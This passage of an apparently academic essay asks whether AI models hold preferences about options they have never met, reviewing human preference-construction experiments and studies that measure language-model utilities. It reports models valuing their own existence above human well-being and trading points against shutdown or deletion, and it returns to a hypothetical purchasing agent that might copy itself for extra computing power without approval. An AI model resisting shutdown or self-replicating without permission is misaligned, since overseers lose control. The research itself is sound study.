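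No number of runs in grids without keys could have revealed this attraction. A dispositional theorist can say that it was in the weights all along. However, the prompt explained what keys and doors were for, which may have suggested to the model that keys were worth having. If so, the instructions helped create the attraction, as the constructed-preference account would predict. Running the same grids with several different explanations of the key would help distinguish the two accounts.

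### Desires as the best explanation of behaviour

Some philosophers think that having beliefs and desires consists only in having dispositions that form a pattern. Interpretationists, following Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, hold that an agent has certain beliefs and desires if its behaviour makes sense as rational in light of them. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses a language agent (a program that combines a language model with a written memory) that sets out to hold a Valentine's Day party. Unless we attribute that goal to the agent, little unifies its many conversations during the day or explains why the party gradually takes shape.

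Interpretationism doesn't require a desire to correspond to any particular state inside the system. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Bibliotechnism, the Novel Reference Problem, and the Attitudes of LLMs*, apply it to cases where language models invent names for new things. These cases are hard to explain if a model only passes on what people have written, as a photocopier does, and would be easier to explain if it had beliefs, desires and intentions.

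In 2025, Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman asked what ChatGPT wants and defended a view they call objective interpretationism. Goldstein compares desires to tectonic plates. On his account, plates exist if and only if geology's best theory includes them, which it does when they help explain what geologists observe. In psychology the data are behaviour, and an agent has a desire if the best theory of its behaviour includes that desire. He regards such desires as real mental states and rejects the suggestion that the system merely acts as if it had them.

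On this view, a system could have a preference about an option it has never represented. Suppose the purchasing agent stops and asks whenever it lacks permission, in many kinds of tasks. The best theory of its behaviour would probably include a general preference for acting with permission, and that preference covers copying even though the agent does not yet represent copying. But if the only evidence is the purchasing record, "it wants the lowest price" and "it wants the lowest price among approved offers" explain the behaviour about equally well. An interpretationist who counted only actual behaviour might then have to conclude that the agent has no determinate preference.

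According to *AI Wellbeing*, interpretationists and dispositionalists differ mainly in emphasis, and both care about how an agent is disposed to act across many situations. Dispositions that split 11 to 9 between two options are therefore still a problem for the interpretationist, because they don't support a theory on which the agent prefers either one.

Looking at more of a system's behaviour can also weaken the case that it has desires. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* describes an experiment in which language models could vary the quality of their work. They did so when the researchers urged them to try hard, gave them a role to play or signalled that a task was harmful, but not when better work would bring about outcomes they had reported preferring in paired choices. The models could evidently adjust their effort, so inability doesn't explain the result. If the purchasing agent says that it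 would rather not start copies, an interpretationist should therefore check whether this preference also explains anything the agent does, such as searching harder for an approved offer.

Critics of interpretationism want evidence from inside the system as well as from its behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examine both internal representations and dispositions to act. Arghal and colleagues argue that behaviour alone can mislead in two ways. A system may fail at a task because it lacks the ability rather than the goal, and a system with unwanted goals may behave well as long as doing so serves those goals. An interpretationist can answer that the second system would behave differently in some other situation, so its dispositions differ from those of a well-meaning system. This answer is little help to a developer who can't safely create that situation.

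Another question is whose preference it would be. Goldstein and Lederman treat each conversation with a model as a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers reaches a similar view using the idea of quasi-desires. A system has quasi-desires if its behaviour can be interpreted as though it had desires, whether or not it really has them. He attributes quasi-desires to virtual entities, each bound to the memory of a conversation, and not to the model itself.

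If they are right, an agent that encounters copying halfway through a negotiation has existed only since that negotiation began, so it can have had a preference about copying no earlier than that. Before then there were only the weights, which were disposed to produce agents of one kind or another. A developer would have to estimate the share of conversations in which the resulting agent prefers copying, and that share could be 95% or 50% even if no individual agent were undecided.

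## Preferences as constructions made when the option is met

On the dispositional account, an agent with a preference should give much the same answer however an option is presented. The constructed-preference account grew out of experiments in which people's answers changed systematically depending on the question, even for simple bets they had plenty of time to study.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

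Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets with about the same average payoff. The safer bet gave a high chance of a modest win, and the long shot gave a lower chance of a large one. People first chose a bet from each pair, then priced each bet separately.

In one example, Lichtenstein and Slovic offered a student two bets. The safer bet had a 35/36 chance of winning 400 points and otherwise lost 100. The long shot had an 11/36 chance of winning 1,600 points and otherwise lost 150. He chose the safer bet all three times. But when they asked for the lowest price at which he would sell each bet, he wanted 400 points for the safer one and 500, 650 and then 550 for the long shot.

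Someone who acts on such answers can lose points without playing either bet. At his final prices, the student would buy the long shot for 550, swap it for the safer bet, which he likes better, and sell that for 400. He would lose 150 points and could then repeat the cycle. The experimenters interviewed 11 of the 14 people in his experiment. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed one only after hearing about this cycle, and two kept their answers.

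Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, repeated the experiment with 44 players in a Las Vegas casino. The 87% reversal rate from the casino mentioned earlier was for a single pair of bets. These are the rates across all the bets analysed, leaving out the casino bets that lost money on average:

| Experiment | People | Chose the safer bet, priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot, priced the safer bet higher |
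|---|---|---|---|
| Selling prices, imaginary bets | 173 | 83% | 6% |
| Buying prices, imaginary bets | 66 | 51% | 27% |
| Selling prices, real bets | 14 | 56% | 11% |
| Casino, selling prices, real bets | 44 | 81% | 10% |

Each percentage is a share of the occasions on which people had chosen the bet named first.

Careless answers can't explain these figures. Suppose that everyone truly prefers one bet in each pair, that *p* is the share of true preferences for the safer bet, and that people slip at one fixed rate when choosing and at another when pricing. Both error rates then cancel out, leaving

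*p*(1 − *p*) = (*ad* − *bc*) / [(*a* + *d*) − (*b* + *c*)]

where *a* and *d* are the shares of answers that consistently favour the safer bet and the long shot, and *b* and *c* are the shares of the two kinds of reversal. In the first experiment the right-hand side is about 0.29. But *p*(1 − *p*) can never exceed 0.25, so no combination of error rates fits. The other two experiments of 1971 also gave values above 0.25.

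Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, usually by too little. Choosing has no such starting point. In their second experiment, the relative size of the two wins affected prices but had almost no effect on choices. The difference between the possible losses affected choices but not prices.

Dietrich and List could accept all of this. In their terms, the question changes which properties count, and a stable weighing relation may lie underneath. Lichtenstein and Slovic still thought this way in 1972, when they wrote that such shortcuts can do an injustice to a person's underlying system of values. So the reversals show that asking in two ways can produce two rankings, without showing that people had no ranking beforehand.

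By 1995, Slovic had adopted the constructed-preference account. He reports an analysis with Tversky and Kahneman of what causes preference reversals. Circular choices accounted for only 10% of them. In the other 90%, the prices people put on bets disagreed with their choices between a bet and a sum of cash, mostly because they had priced the long shot too high. Slovic warns against concluding that choices reveal existing preferences and prices distort them, because "too high" here means only higher than the choices imply.

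In another of his examples, which doesn't involve gambling, people compared two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When asked to choose, 67% took the programme that saved more lives. Other groups saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled it in to make the two equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. It is hard to say which result reflects what people really think about lives and money.

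Economists eventually eliminated reversals in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. People may have discovered what they had wanted all along, or they may have learned to give consistent answers. Slovic and two colleagues advised people who run environmental surveys to think of themselves as architects who help build a value, not as archaeologists who uncover one. A developer who interviews the purchasing agent about copying may also be helping to build the preference they are asking about.

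### Arbitrary prices in a sensible order

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products and asked whether they would buy each one for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing that either answer could commit them to buying a product. Students with numbers in the top fifth were willing to pay an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth. The students had little idea what price to put on the keyboard, yet more than 95% of them valued it above a trackball.

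Because the students may just have been unsure what a keyboard was worth, the researchers used an unpleasant noise in later experiments, which has no market price, and let people hear it first. They asked 90 students whether they would listen again for a payment based on digits of their social security number, then asked for the lowest payment they would accept for noises of different lengths. Students with numbers above the middle of the range asked for $5.76 on average, and the rest asked for $3.55.

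The order of the questions mattered too:

| Order of the noises | Payment asked for 100 seconds | For 300 seconds | For 600 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest first | $3.78 | $5.56 | $7.15 |
| Longest first | $2.01 | $3.65 | $5.16 |

Everyone asked for more money to hear a longer noise, as people with stable preferences would, but the amount depended on the price they had started from. Ariely and colleagues think that people begin with a range of acceptable prices, that something irrelevant settles their first answer within that range, and that they then fit their later answers to the first. In another experiment, the first suggested price still affected people's third answer, even though they had seen two more suggested prices by then and the latest one pushed their answers in the opposite direction.

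So consistent answers are weak evidence that the preference existed before the first answer. A language model's earlier answers stay in its context, so a tester who asks the purchasing agent 20 questions about copying in one conversation may be measuring how well the agent sticks to its first reply. Asking in separate conversations that open in different ways is a better test.

The experiments are compatible with rankings that exist in advance. When the 90 students ranked the noise against ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus or finding spoiled milk, their social security numbers had no detectable effect on the ranking. If a preference is a ranking, one could say that their preferences were stable and only the prices were arbitrary.

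This defence is limited because many rankings depend on how much of one thing an agent would give up for another. Judging by the average prices they gave, students with high numbers would mostly have chosen the keyboard over $30, while those with low numbers would mostly have chosen the cash. The purchasing agent might likewise favour both approval and low prices without any settled rate of exchange between them, in which case it would have no determinate preference about copying.

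In some cases, even whether a person likes or dislikes an option seems to be unsettled. *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, presents three studies in which people had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even though they had already tried a sample of it.

The psychologist Norbert Schwarz goes further than most in *Attitude Construction*, arguing that construction can explain the main findings about attitudes without assuming any enduring dispositions. (He is not the Schwarz who criticised Dietrich and List.) He argues that people believe in such dispositions partly because observers tend to explain behaviour by character. He also thinks that evaluations ought to vary with the situation, since their purpose is to guide action in it. The stable order in the noise experiments is a problem for the strongest form of this view, because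 it is easier to explain if people already had at least a dislike of noise.

### Valuing a food from its ingredients

The noise experiments concern things people had already experienced, but in 2013 the neuroscientists Helen Barron, Raymond Dolan and Timothy Behrens studied how people value something new. They invented 13 foods, each combining two familiar ones that participants had not tasted together, such as tea and jelly or avocado and raspberry. In a brain scanner, 19 people looked at photographs of the new foods and chose between them, having agreed to eat one of their choices afterwards.

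To find out how the participants arrived at a value, the researchers used the fact that a group of brain cells responds less strongly to something it has just responded to. If thinking of tea jelly involves the cells that represent tea, the response to tea jelly should be weaker just after a person thinks of tea than just after she thinks of avocado. The participants had learned to associate each food with abstract shapes. In the scanner they saw one shape after another and imagined the matching food, so a resemblance between pictures of the foods could not produce the effect.

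As predicted, the response was weaker in the medial prefrontal cortex, which is active when people value things, and in the hippocampus, which is involved in memory. In the prefrontal region, thinking of jelly also weakened the response to tea, as if the two had become linked. This effect was stronger in participants who valued the new foods more, but how much they valued the separate ingredients did not predict it. The researchers concluded that people imagine the new food by combining memories of its parts and value the result.

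A second group of 20 tasted each new food once before the experiment and showed less sign of assembling it from its parts. The difference between the groups was clear in the hippocampus but only borderline in the prefrontal cortex (*p* = 0.053). In the group that had not tasted the new foods, the effect faded after the first of three sessions. Imagining each food repeatedly may have given them a representation of the whole, so they no longer had to assemble it.

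This result fits both accounts. The participants had no stored value to look up and worked one out on the spot, as the constructed-preference account describes. But they worked it out from memories they already had. If those memories would have led to the same value on any occasion, a dispositional theorist can say the participants were disposed to like tea jelly all along.

The experiment doesn't settle whether they would have. The two groups chose about equally consistently, and the average values they gave the foods in the imagining task did not differ significantly. This suggests that values assembled from parts were not very different from values based on tasting, though groups this small could easily miss a real difference. The researchers also didn't describe the foods in different ways to see whether the values changed. For the imagining task, they picked only foods whose ingredients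 the participant already liked, so there was less conflict to resolve than there might have been.

When people value things from memory, their valuations can depend on what comes to mind. *Cognitive and neural principles of a memory bias on preferential choices* (Kraemer, Weilbächer and colleagues, 2022) reviews experiments in which people learned where snacks were on a screen and then chose between two hidden ones. When they remembered only one of the two, they tended to choose it, even if they liked it somewhat less than the average snack. If something similar holds for new foods, a person with stable memories could still construct different values for the same food on different days, depending on which memories came to mind.

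### Whether people have preferences about things that don't exist yet

The marketing scholar Itamar Simonson had found evidence that people construct their preferences, but in 2008 he argued that researchers had taken the idea too far. He thought much of the evidence shows only that people find it hard to judge absolute amounts and trade-offs, so they rely on whatever comparison is available. He argued that people also have "inherent preferences", which make them receptive or unreceptive to certain things, including some that nobody has made yet.

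In *Regarding Inherent Preferences*, his reply to critics, Simonson holds that how much someone will like liquorice, chilli peppers or the Nintendo Wii is largely determined before she first tries it, though circumstances may mask the disposition. He doesn't think of this disposition as an attitude stored in the mind, conscious or otherwise, and he allows that it can change while dormant. The dispositional account of AI preferences is similar, and it also allows that retraining can change a preference before anything has revealed it.

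Simonson's example of a dormant preference was a pillow that he liked at once in a shop. In *The Synthesis of Preference*, Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift (2008) agree with much of his argument, but they ask whether the pillow activated a dormant preference or whether something about the shop made it attractive. They say it is currently difficult to show which of the two produced a given choice.

Simonson suggests that inherent preferences matter more when people experience a thing than when they read about it or compare it with others. But according to *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008), another reply to him, context can influence how much people enjoy something as well as how much they expect to enjoy it. Experience is therefore not a neutral test of inherent preferences. The reply also calls the word "inherent" unclear and points out that constructed preferences can be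 stable. Someone who always constructs her answer in the same way from the same information will keep reaching the same answer.

Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2025), in *A Theory of Preference Discovery*, assume that people have true tastes but must learn what they are. In their theory, choices eventually stabilise, though not necessarily at the true preferences, and people become too pessimistic about things they haven't tried. This makes sense because someone who wrongly expects to like celeriac will buy some and discover the mistake, but someone who wrongly expects to dislike it has no reason to try it.

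The evidence is better for a much cruder disposition. Hepler and Albarracín (2013), in *Attitudes Without Objects*, proposed that people differ in their general tendency to like or dislike things, and found that this tendency predicts how they react to something new. People who like bicycles, for instance, are somewhat more likely to like architecture and taxes. So part of what determines a person's reaction to an unfamiliar object exists before they encounter it.

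However, this falls well short of a preference between two new options. A tendency to like everything a little more raises the appeal of both options without determining which ranks higher. A purchasing agent that tends to approve of proposals might say yes both when asked whether it would like to start copies and when asked whether it would like to buy from the list. Only a direct choice between the two, worded in several ways, would be evidence of which it prefers.

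### Stable ingredients, assembled on contact

Kivetz and colleagues propose an intermediate position, much like the one that Dietrich and List's model allows. In their view, people have fairly stable dispositions towards broad qualities such as comfort, speed or sweetness, and these combine into a preference when they encounter a particular product. Before the Wii existed, someone might already have wanted games to feel lifelike, but she had no preference about a controller that responds to her hand movements because she had never come across one.

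To show how the two parts might combine, Kivetz and colleagues cite a formula that Tversky and Simonson published in 1993:

*V*(*x*, *S*) = *v*(*x*) + *θ* *g*(*x*, *S*)

Here *v*(*x*) is the value option *x* has for the agent whatever the context, *g*(*x*, *S*) is what the context *S* adds or takes away, and *θ* is the weight of the context. Tversky and Simonson were concerned with the effect of the other options on offer, but *S* can also stand for how the question is worded or when it comes up in a negotiation.

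It follows that the agent ranks *x* above *y* in every context if and only if

*v*(*x*) − *v*(*y*) > *θ* [*g*(*y*, *S*) − *g*(*x*, *S*)] for every *S*

For the agent to have a preference before it meets an option, the difference in value it brings to the choice must be larger than any shift the context can cause. Suppose buying from the list is worth 10 to the purchasing agent, copying is worth 4, and context can shift the difference by at most 3. The agent then prefers buying from the list however the choice comes up, and it did so before anyone mentioned copying. If a larger saving makes copying worth 9, the difference falls to 1, so some contexts will favour the list and others copying.

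A tester sees only choices made in particular contexts, so she would have to decide how much each context counts, as with the paraphrases that split 11 to 9. She would need to do this before concluding that the agent still prefers the list in the second case because 10 is more than 9.

The intermediate position predicts that the agent's choices will agree across framings when the ingredients favor the same option and disagree when the ingredients conflict. If the user approves of copies and they save money, the agent should choose copying under almost any wording. If copies save nothing and the user hasn't approved them, it should choose the list. In the original case, where copies save money but the user hasn't approved them, the wording may affect the choice.

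The human experiments fit this fairly well, though nobody designed them to test it. Nearly everyone valued the keyboard above the trackball and a highly rated wine above a lower-rated one. The large reversals occurred when each option was better in a different respect, as when people chose between a likely win and a large one or weighed lives against money.

A developer could test the prediction on the purchasing agent by varying the wording and raising the saving from nothing to 50%, while always stating all the relevant facts. If the agent has a complete ranking in advance, it should switch from the list to copying at about the same saving under every wording, or never switch. If its preference is formed entirely when it meets the option, the wording should affect its choice even when copying saves nothing.

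The intermediate position implies that the agent has determinate preferences at some levels of saving but not at others. For example, the agent might switch from the list to copying at a saving of 10% when the description opens with the savings, and at 30% when it opens with the permissions. It would then have a determinate preference for the list below 10%, for copying above 30%, and no determinate preference in between. The width of that range would measure how much the agent's choice depends on the way it encounters the option.

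All this assumes that the new option is made up of features the agent already cares about or is indifferent to. If the agent has no settled attitude to the extra computing power that copying brings, the wording could sway its choice even when price and approval favor the same option, and a developer who varied only the saving would not know why.

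## Measuring whether a model's choices are consistent enough to count as preferences

To find out where the purchasing agent switches from the list to copying, a developer has to turn many sampled replies into a ranking. Most researchers have a model choose between two options at a time, then check whether assigning one number to each option can account for all its choices.

### From single answers to a ranking

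Suppose the developer compares three ways of getting office paper: buying from the approved list, asking the user to approve a new supplier, and bargaining through copies. She puts two of them in a question, labels them A and B, and tells the agent to reply with only the letter. She asks ten times in one order and ten times in the other, always in a fresh conversation. Say the agent answers like this:

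| Choice | When listed first | When listed second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The list over asking | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 16 of 20 |
| Asking over copying | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15 of 20 |

Next she fits a utility to each option, which is a number for how strongly the agent favours it. In a common version, the Thurstonian model, an option's utility varies at random from one choice to the next around an average *μ*, with a spread *σ*, and the agent picks whichever option comes out higher. The probability that it picks *x* over *y* is then

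*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ( [*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)] / √[*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)] )

where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns a gap in utility into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a large gap gives nearly 100%. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the square root equal 1 for every pair. Choosing the list over asking 80% of the time then takes a gap of 0.84, and choosing asking over copying 75% of the time takes a gap of 0.67. If copying has a utility of 0, asking has 0.67 and the list has 1.51.

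These numbers don't yet show that the agent's preferences are consistent, because two gaps can always be chosen to match two results. The third pair, which the developer held back, provides the test. The list's utility is 1.51 higher than copying's, so the agent should choose the list about 93% of the time, or in roughly 19 answers out of 20. If it does, one set of utilities fits all three comparisons. If it instead chooses copying in 14 answers out of 20, its preferences are circular and no three utilities can fit them.

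The usual accuracy score is less strict than this. It checks only whether the utilities predict which option the model chooses more often in each held-out pair. If the model chose the list 11 times out of 20, the prediction would count as correct even though the utilities predicted 19.

Asking in both orders is meant to cancel out any habit of picking the first option, but it can also make that habit look like indifference. An agent that always answers "A" chooses each option in every pair exactly 10 times out of 20. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, added a term for position to their fit and found large position biases in several of the 20 models they tested. The developer should therefore check the results for each order separately before adding them together.

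A single comparison is also easy to over-interpret. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that when a model answers with one token, its sampling rule is identical to the logit model, which economists use to describe choices by people with partly random utilities. The network's scores for the labels "A" and "B" therefore serve as utilities, whatever the labels stand for. They are evidence of a preference only if the same utilities still predict the model's choices when the options are paired differently, reordered or reworded.

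### Utilities for hundreds of outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) applied this procedure to 23 language models and 500 outcomes, such as receiving a ceramic coffee mug, physicists discovering a new particle, and the model stopping an attempt to shut it down. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they sampled a subset, by default about 9,000, and collected 20 answers to each pair.

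They compared the results with those of a program that answers at random:

| Measure | Random answers | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs whose winner the utilities predicted | 50.3% | 92.0% |
| Average share of answers for the more popular option | 58.7% | 90.3% |

The random program scores above 50% on the second measure because 20 coin flips seldom split evenly. The researchers also checked sets of three outcomes for circular choices, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. Coin flips would produce a circle in a quarter of these sets, but the largest models did so in fewer than 1%.

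Larger models made more consistent and more decisive choices. The accuracy of the fitted utilities had a correlation of 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire, larger models more often named the option with the highest fitted utility. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models, including some that nobody intended, such as valuing the model's own existence above human well-being.

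These results give the dispositional account some support. Probably no one trained GPT-4o to compare a coffee mug with a new particle, and the model can't copy its answers from other conversations. If thousands of such answers fit one ranking, something that was in the model before the questions must explain the fit.

They don't show that the ranking extends to options outside the set. Every outcome in a held-out pair also appears in other pairs, from which the researchers estimated its utility. If they had left out the coffee mug, they could not have worked out its utility from the other 499. Predicting a choice about an option the model has not faced requires knowing which properties of options the model responds to, and a list of utilities doesn't include those.

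### Changing one property at a time

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether a model's ranking carries over to altered versions of the same outcomes. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' set and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each by changing a single property. They kept 100 of these seven-step ladders after people and another model checked them.

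The slides for *Incoherent Values?* show a ladder of increasingly intense versions of the outcome "A human is happy for ten minutes." The bottom step is a faint flicker of contentment, and the top step is happiness more intense than any the person has felt before. The researchers compared the steps with one another, then compared each step with 30 fixed alternatives, such as saving an alligator from death. A model that ranks more happiness above less should choose each step over the alternatives at least as often as it chooses the step below.

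In direct comparisons between steps, the models chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average. Against a fixed alternative, their choices followed the order of the ladder without a single dip in only 59.5% of cases. These are some of the individual results:

| Model | Chose the better step | No dip against a fixed alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 98.2% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, with reasoning | 99.2% | 74.3% |
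| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.9% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 99.4% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4, without reasoning | 99.0% | 41.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, without reasoning | 95.8% | 25.3% |
| GLM-4.5 before post-training | not measured | 10.1% |

Model size made no clear difference. GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small, older model, did about as well as GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Reasoning raised the scores of all three sizes of GPT-5.4 but lowered the score of the post-trained GLM-4.5 from 79.5% to 70.7%.

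The test is strict because it counts every dip, including those that aren't reversals. A model might choose the happiness every time at one step and half the time at the next without ever favouring the alligator. The share of ladders with a dip, about 40%, therefore overstates how often preferences are circular. But the test is lenient towards a model whose choices stay the same along the ladder, since it passes. Opus 4.6 got the best score, but its average choices barely changed from the bottom of the ladders to the top.

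The method probably also contributed to the lowest score. Ajayi and colleagues used token probabilities to measure the preferences of GLM-4.5 as it was before post-training, but for the other models they counted answers given at a temperature of 0. Repeated answers at that setting are mostly alike, so steps often tie, and a tie counts as a pass. Probabilities almost never tie, so a dip of even a fraction of a percentage point counts as a failure. By a measure that allows small dips, this version of GLM-4.5 followed the ladders slightly better than the average model. Even 10.1% is far above chance, because seven different values in random order would rise at every step only once in 5,040 tries.

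Ajayi and colleagues concede that some neighbouring steps may be too similar for a model to tell apart. The 97.3% figure suggests that models can usually tell them apart side by side, but a direct comparison also draws attention to the one property that differs, whereas comparing each step with an alligator doesn't. In the slides' example, the post-trained GLM-4.5 chose the happiness less often at the fourth step than at the third. The fourth step is the plain original sentence, while the third explains in detail how mild the happiness is. Perhaps the extra detail made the third step more appealing. In Dietrich and List's terms, the comparison with an alligator may have let properties unrelated to how happy the person was affect the choice.

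The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Most pairs drawn from 500 assorted outcomes are far apart in value, so a rough ranking predicts choices between them well. Neighbouring steps on a ladder are close in value, so a rough ranking often predicts those choices wrongly. The purchasing agent might likewise be consistent about fraud and late deliveries, and reliably prefer a 20% saving to a 10% one, yet waver over copying because copying is close to the list in value.

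### Points against shutdown

The purchasing agent's choice about copying also affects the agent itself, since it would control more computing power. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) studied how models trade a goal against consequences for themselves. Eight models played a game in which they picked 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. The instructions told them to maximise points but said that picking 3 would bring a penalty, such as deletion, shutdown, reduced computing power or more human oversight. The researchers varied the penalty from 0 (none) to 10 and collected 50 answers at each level. One version had no penalty, and picking 2 earned the model free time.

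A model that weighs points against the cost should pick 3 less often as the cost rises. With eight models and six kinds of consequence, there were 48 combinations:

| Pattern | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Smooth, large change | 1 |
| Clear switch at some level | 4 |
| Weak trade-off | 17 |
| No trade-off | 26 |

Mikaelson and colleagues count only the 5 of 48 cases in the first two rows as showing meaningful coherence, although the level of the cost had a statistically significant effect in 23. They conclude that current systems lack unified preferences. They also tested whether the models were avoiding shutdown only to earn more points later, by telling them that it was the final round. The results didn't fit that explanation well.

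The figure of 5 depends heavily on the criteria. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from always picking 3 to never picking it as restrictions on its capabilities grew, but the combination counts as weak because the change was irregular. The "no trade-off" group includes four games in which Claude Opus 4.1 made the same choice at every level. The researchers note that Claude models strongly resisted giving up the points. A model that takes three points at every level is perfectly consistent, but it may either rank points above everything else in those games or be following the instruction to maximise them.

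When the consequence was deletion, Opus 4.1 took the three points at level 0 but never at level 1 or above, which is as clear a ranking as the game could produce. Sonnet 4.5 accepted the risk up to level 4 and refused it at higher levels. The procedure therefore showed firm preferences about some consequences and erratic choices about others, sometimes in a single model.

### Whether measured preferences predict conduct

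None of the models in this game actually lost computing power or gained free time. A developer wants to know what the purchasing agent will do once the copying tool works, so it matters whether a model's answers to hypothetical questions match what it does when the options are real.

Wang and colleagues gave each choice a consequence by having the model do the task it picked. In one experiment, 20 models chose which of two questions to answer. They tended to choose questions that asked them to explain concepts, and to avoid those that asked for product recommendations or ethical judgements, or to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. Nearly all of them most favoured one category, which the researchers had built by working backwards from what models write when free to write anything. The models also chose the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting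 words alphabetically, than when it was creative.

Like Mazeika and colleagues, Wang and colleagues found that more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. They argue that many of these preferences are hard to explain by the rewards used in training, since developers often reward models for doing tedious work. If so, a developer can't work out the purchasing agent's preferences from its training objectives alone.

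Models' advice closely follows their measured preferences. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) had five models rank possible recipients of donations, then asked them in separate conversations which of two recipients a user should give to. The two rankings had correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. These are high but unsurprising, because "which do you prefer?" and "which should I give to?" are nearly the same question. All five models also more often refused to give advice when the recipients were ones they ranked low, which is more telling because nobody had asked them to act on their preferences.

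The link weakens when the preferred outcome is a reward for good work. Slama and colleagues told models that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one did slightly worse, and two showed no clear difference. Even in the model with the strongest link, accuracy rose only from 88.9% to 89.5%. On longer tasks that required software tools, the researchers found no significant effect, but they tested only ten recipients and say they could have missed a small one.

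Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, give the full results of the experiment described in *Do LLMs Have Desires?*. Seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for imaginary competitions. One prompt said that if the essay won, a sponsor would pay for a project to save 60 giant pandas. Other language models then judged pairs of texts without knowing what had been promised:

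| Comparison | How often the text named first won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Told to make a great effort against not told | 76.8% |
| Called "world-class" against called "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance. Yet the same models' paired choices were consistent enough that utilities fitted to them predicted the choice in 94.4% of held-out pairs. Even a promise to save 1,000 human lives produced no better work than no promise.

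In the comments on *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a reader objected that the models could probably tell that the competition was fake. Ackerman replied that harmful outcomes did affect quality in the same kind of prompt, and that models rarely mentioned this suspicion when they reasoned in writing. Another reader cited *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), which reports that models' stated motivation corresponds to the tasks they choose. Ackerman answered that a model that says it likes a task may just be predicting how well it will do.

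Zhou and Ackerman infer that paired choices don't identify desires that motivate a model, so unwelcome preferences found this way are not necessarily a safety concern. That seems right for effort, but the purchasing agent's decision about copying is itself a choice between two options. An agent could put the same effort into every negotiation and still start copies whenever it has the chance. Slama and colleagues also suggest that training for helpfulness may suppress the effect of preferences on performance. If so, that effect could reappear where the training has less influence. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most capable models of the time because of the cost.

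The general principles a model endorses are a poor predictor of its choices in particular cases. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models about a principle and then gave them specific cases. The probability that a model favoured the principle moved by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. For example, GPT-4.1 agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It then steered an imaginary car into one person to spare five, but refused to steer it into two.

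Some of this is less inconsistent than it looks. An agent can consistently accept one death to save five people but not to save two, and some of the paired questions also differ in subject. One asks what people in general look for in a partner, while its specific version asks whom "Peter" or "Kate" likes. Wang and colleagues add that the specific cases were hypothetical, so they did not show what a model does when its choice has consequences. Still, a purchasing agent's endorsement of the principle "never act without approval" gives the developer little evidence of what it will do when copying would save 30%.

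### What goes wrong when the option is new

When a developer asks about an option that the agent has never met, her description is everything the agent knows about it. Suppose she describes copying in three ways to two agents and gets these results:

| How the description opens | First agent chooses the list | Second agent chooses the list |
|---|---|---|
| With the saving | 84% | 12% |
| With the missing approval | 92% | 86% |
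| With how the tool works | 88% | 38% |

If she had used only the first description, she would have concluded that the second agent clearly prefers copying. The held-out test would not have revealed the problem, because every pair that included copying would have used the same sentence, and the agent may respond to that sentence very consistently. A good fit would then show that the agent reacts consistently to a description, but not that it has a preference about the option.

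It is better to enter each description into the fit as a separate option than to average over the descriptions, which would make the second agent look almost indifferent. With the same simplified formula as before and the list's utility set to 0, copying gets utilities of −1.0, −1.4 and −1.2 for the first agent, all well below the list. For the second agent it gets 1.2, −1.1 and 0.3. The spread between descriptions of the same option is now on the same scale as the gap between copying and the list, so the developer can see whether the wording is enough to change which option gets the higher utility.

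A model's choices can also depend on the language in which the options are described. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) retested eight models on English translations of 18 dilemmas. The models' choice probabilities moved by about 0.20 on average, and each model switched sides on two to six of the dilemmas.

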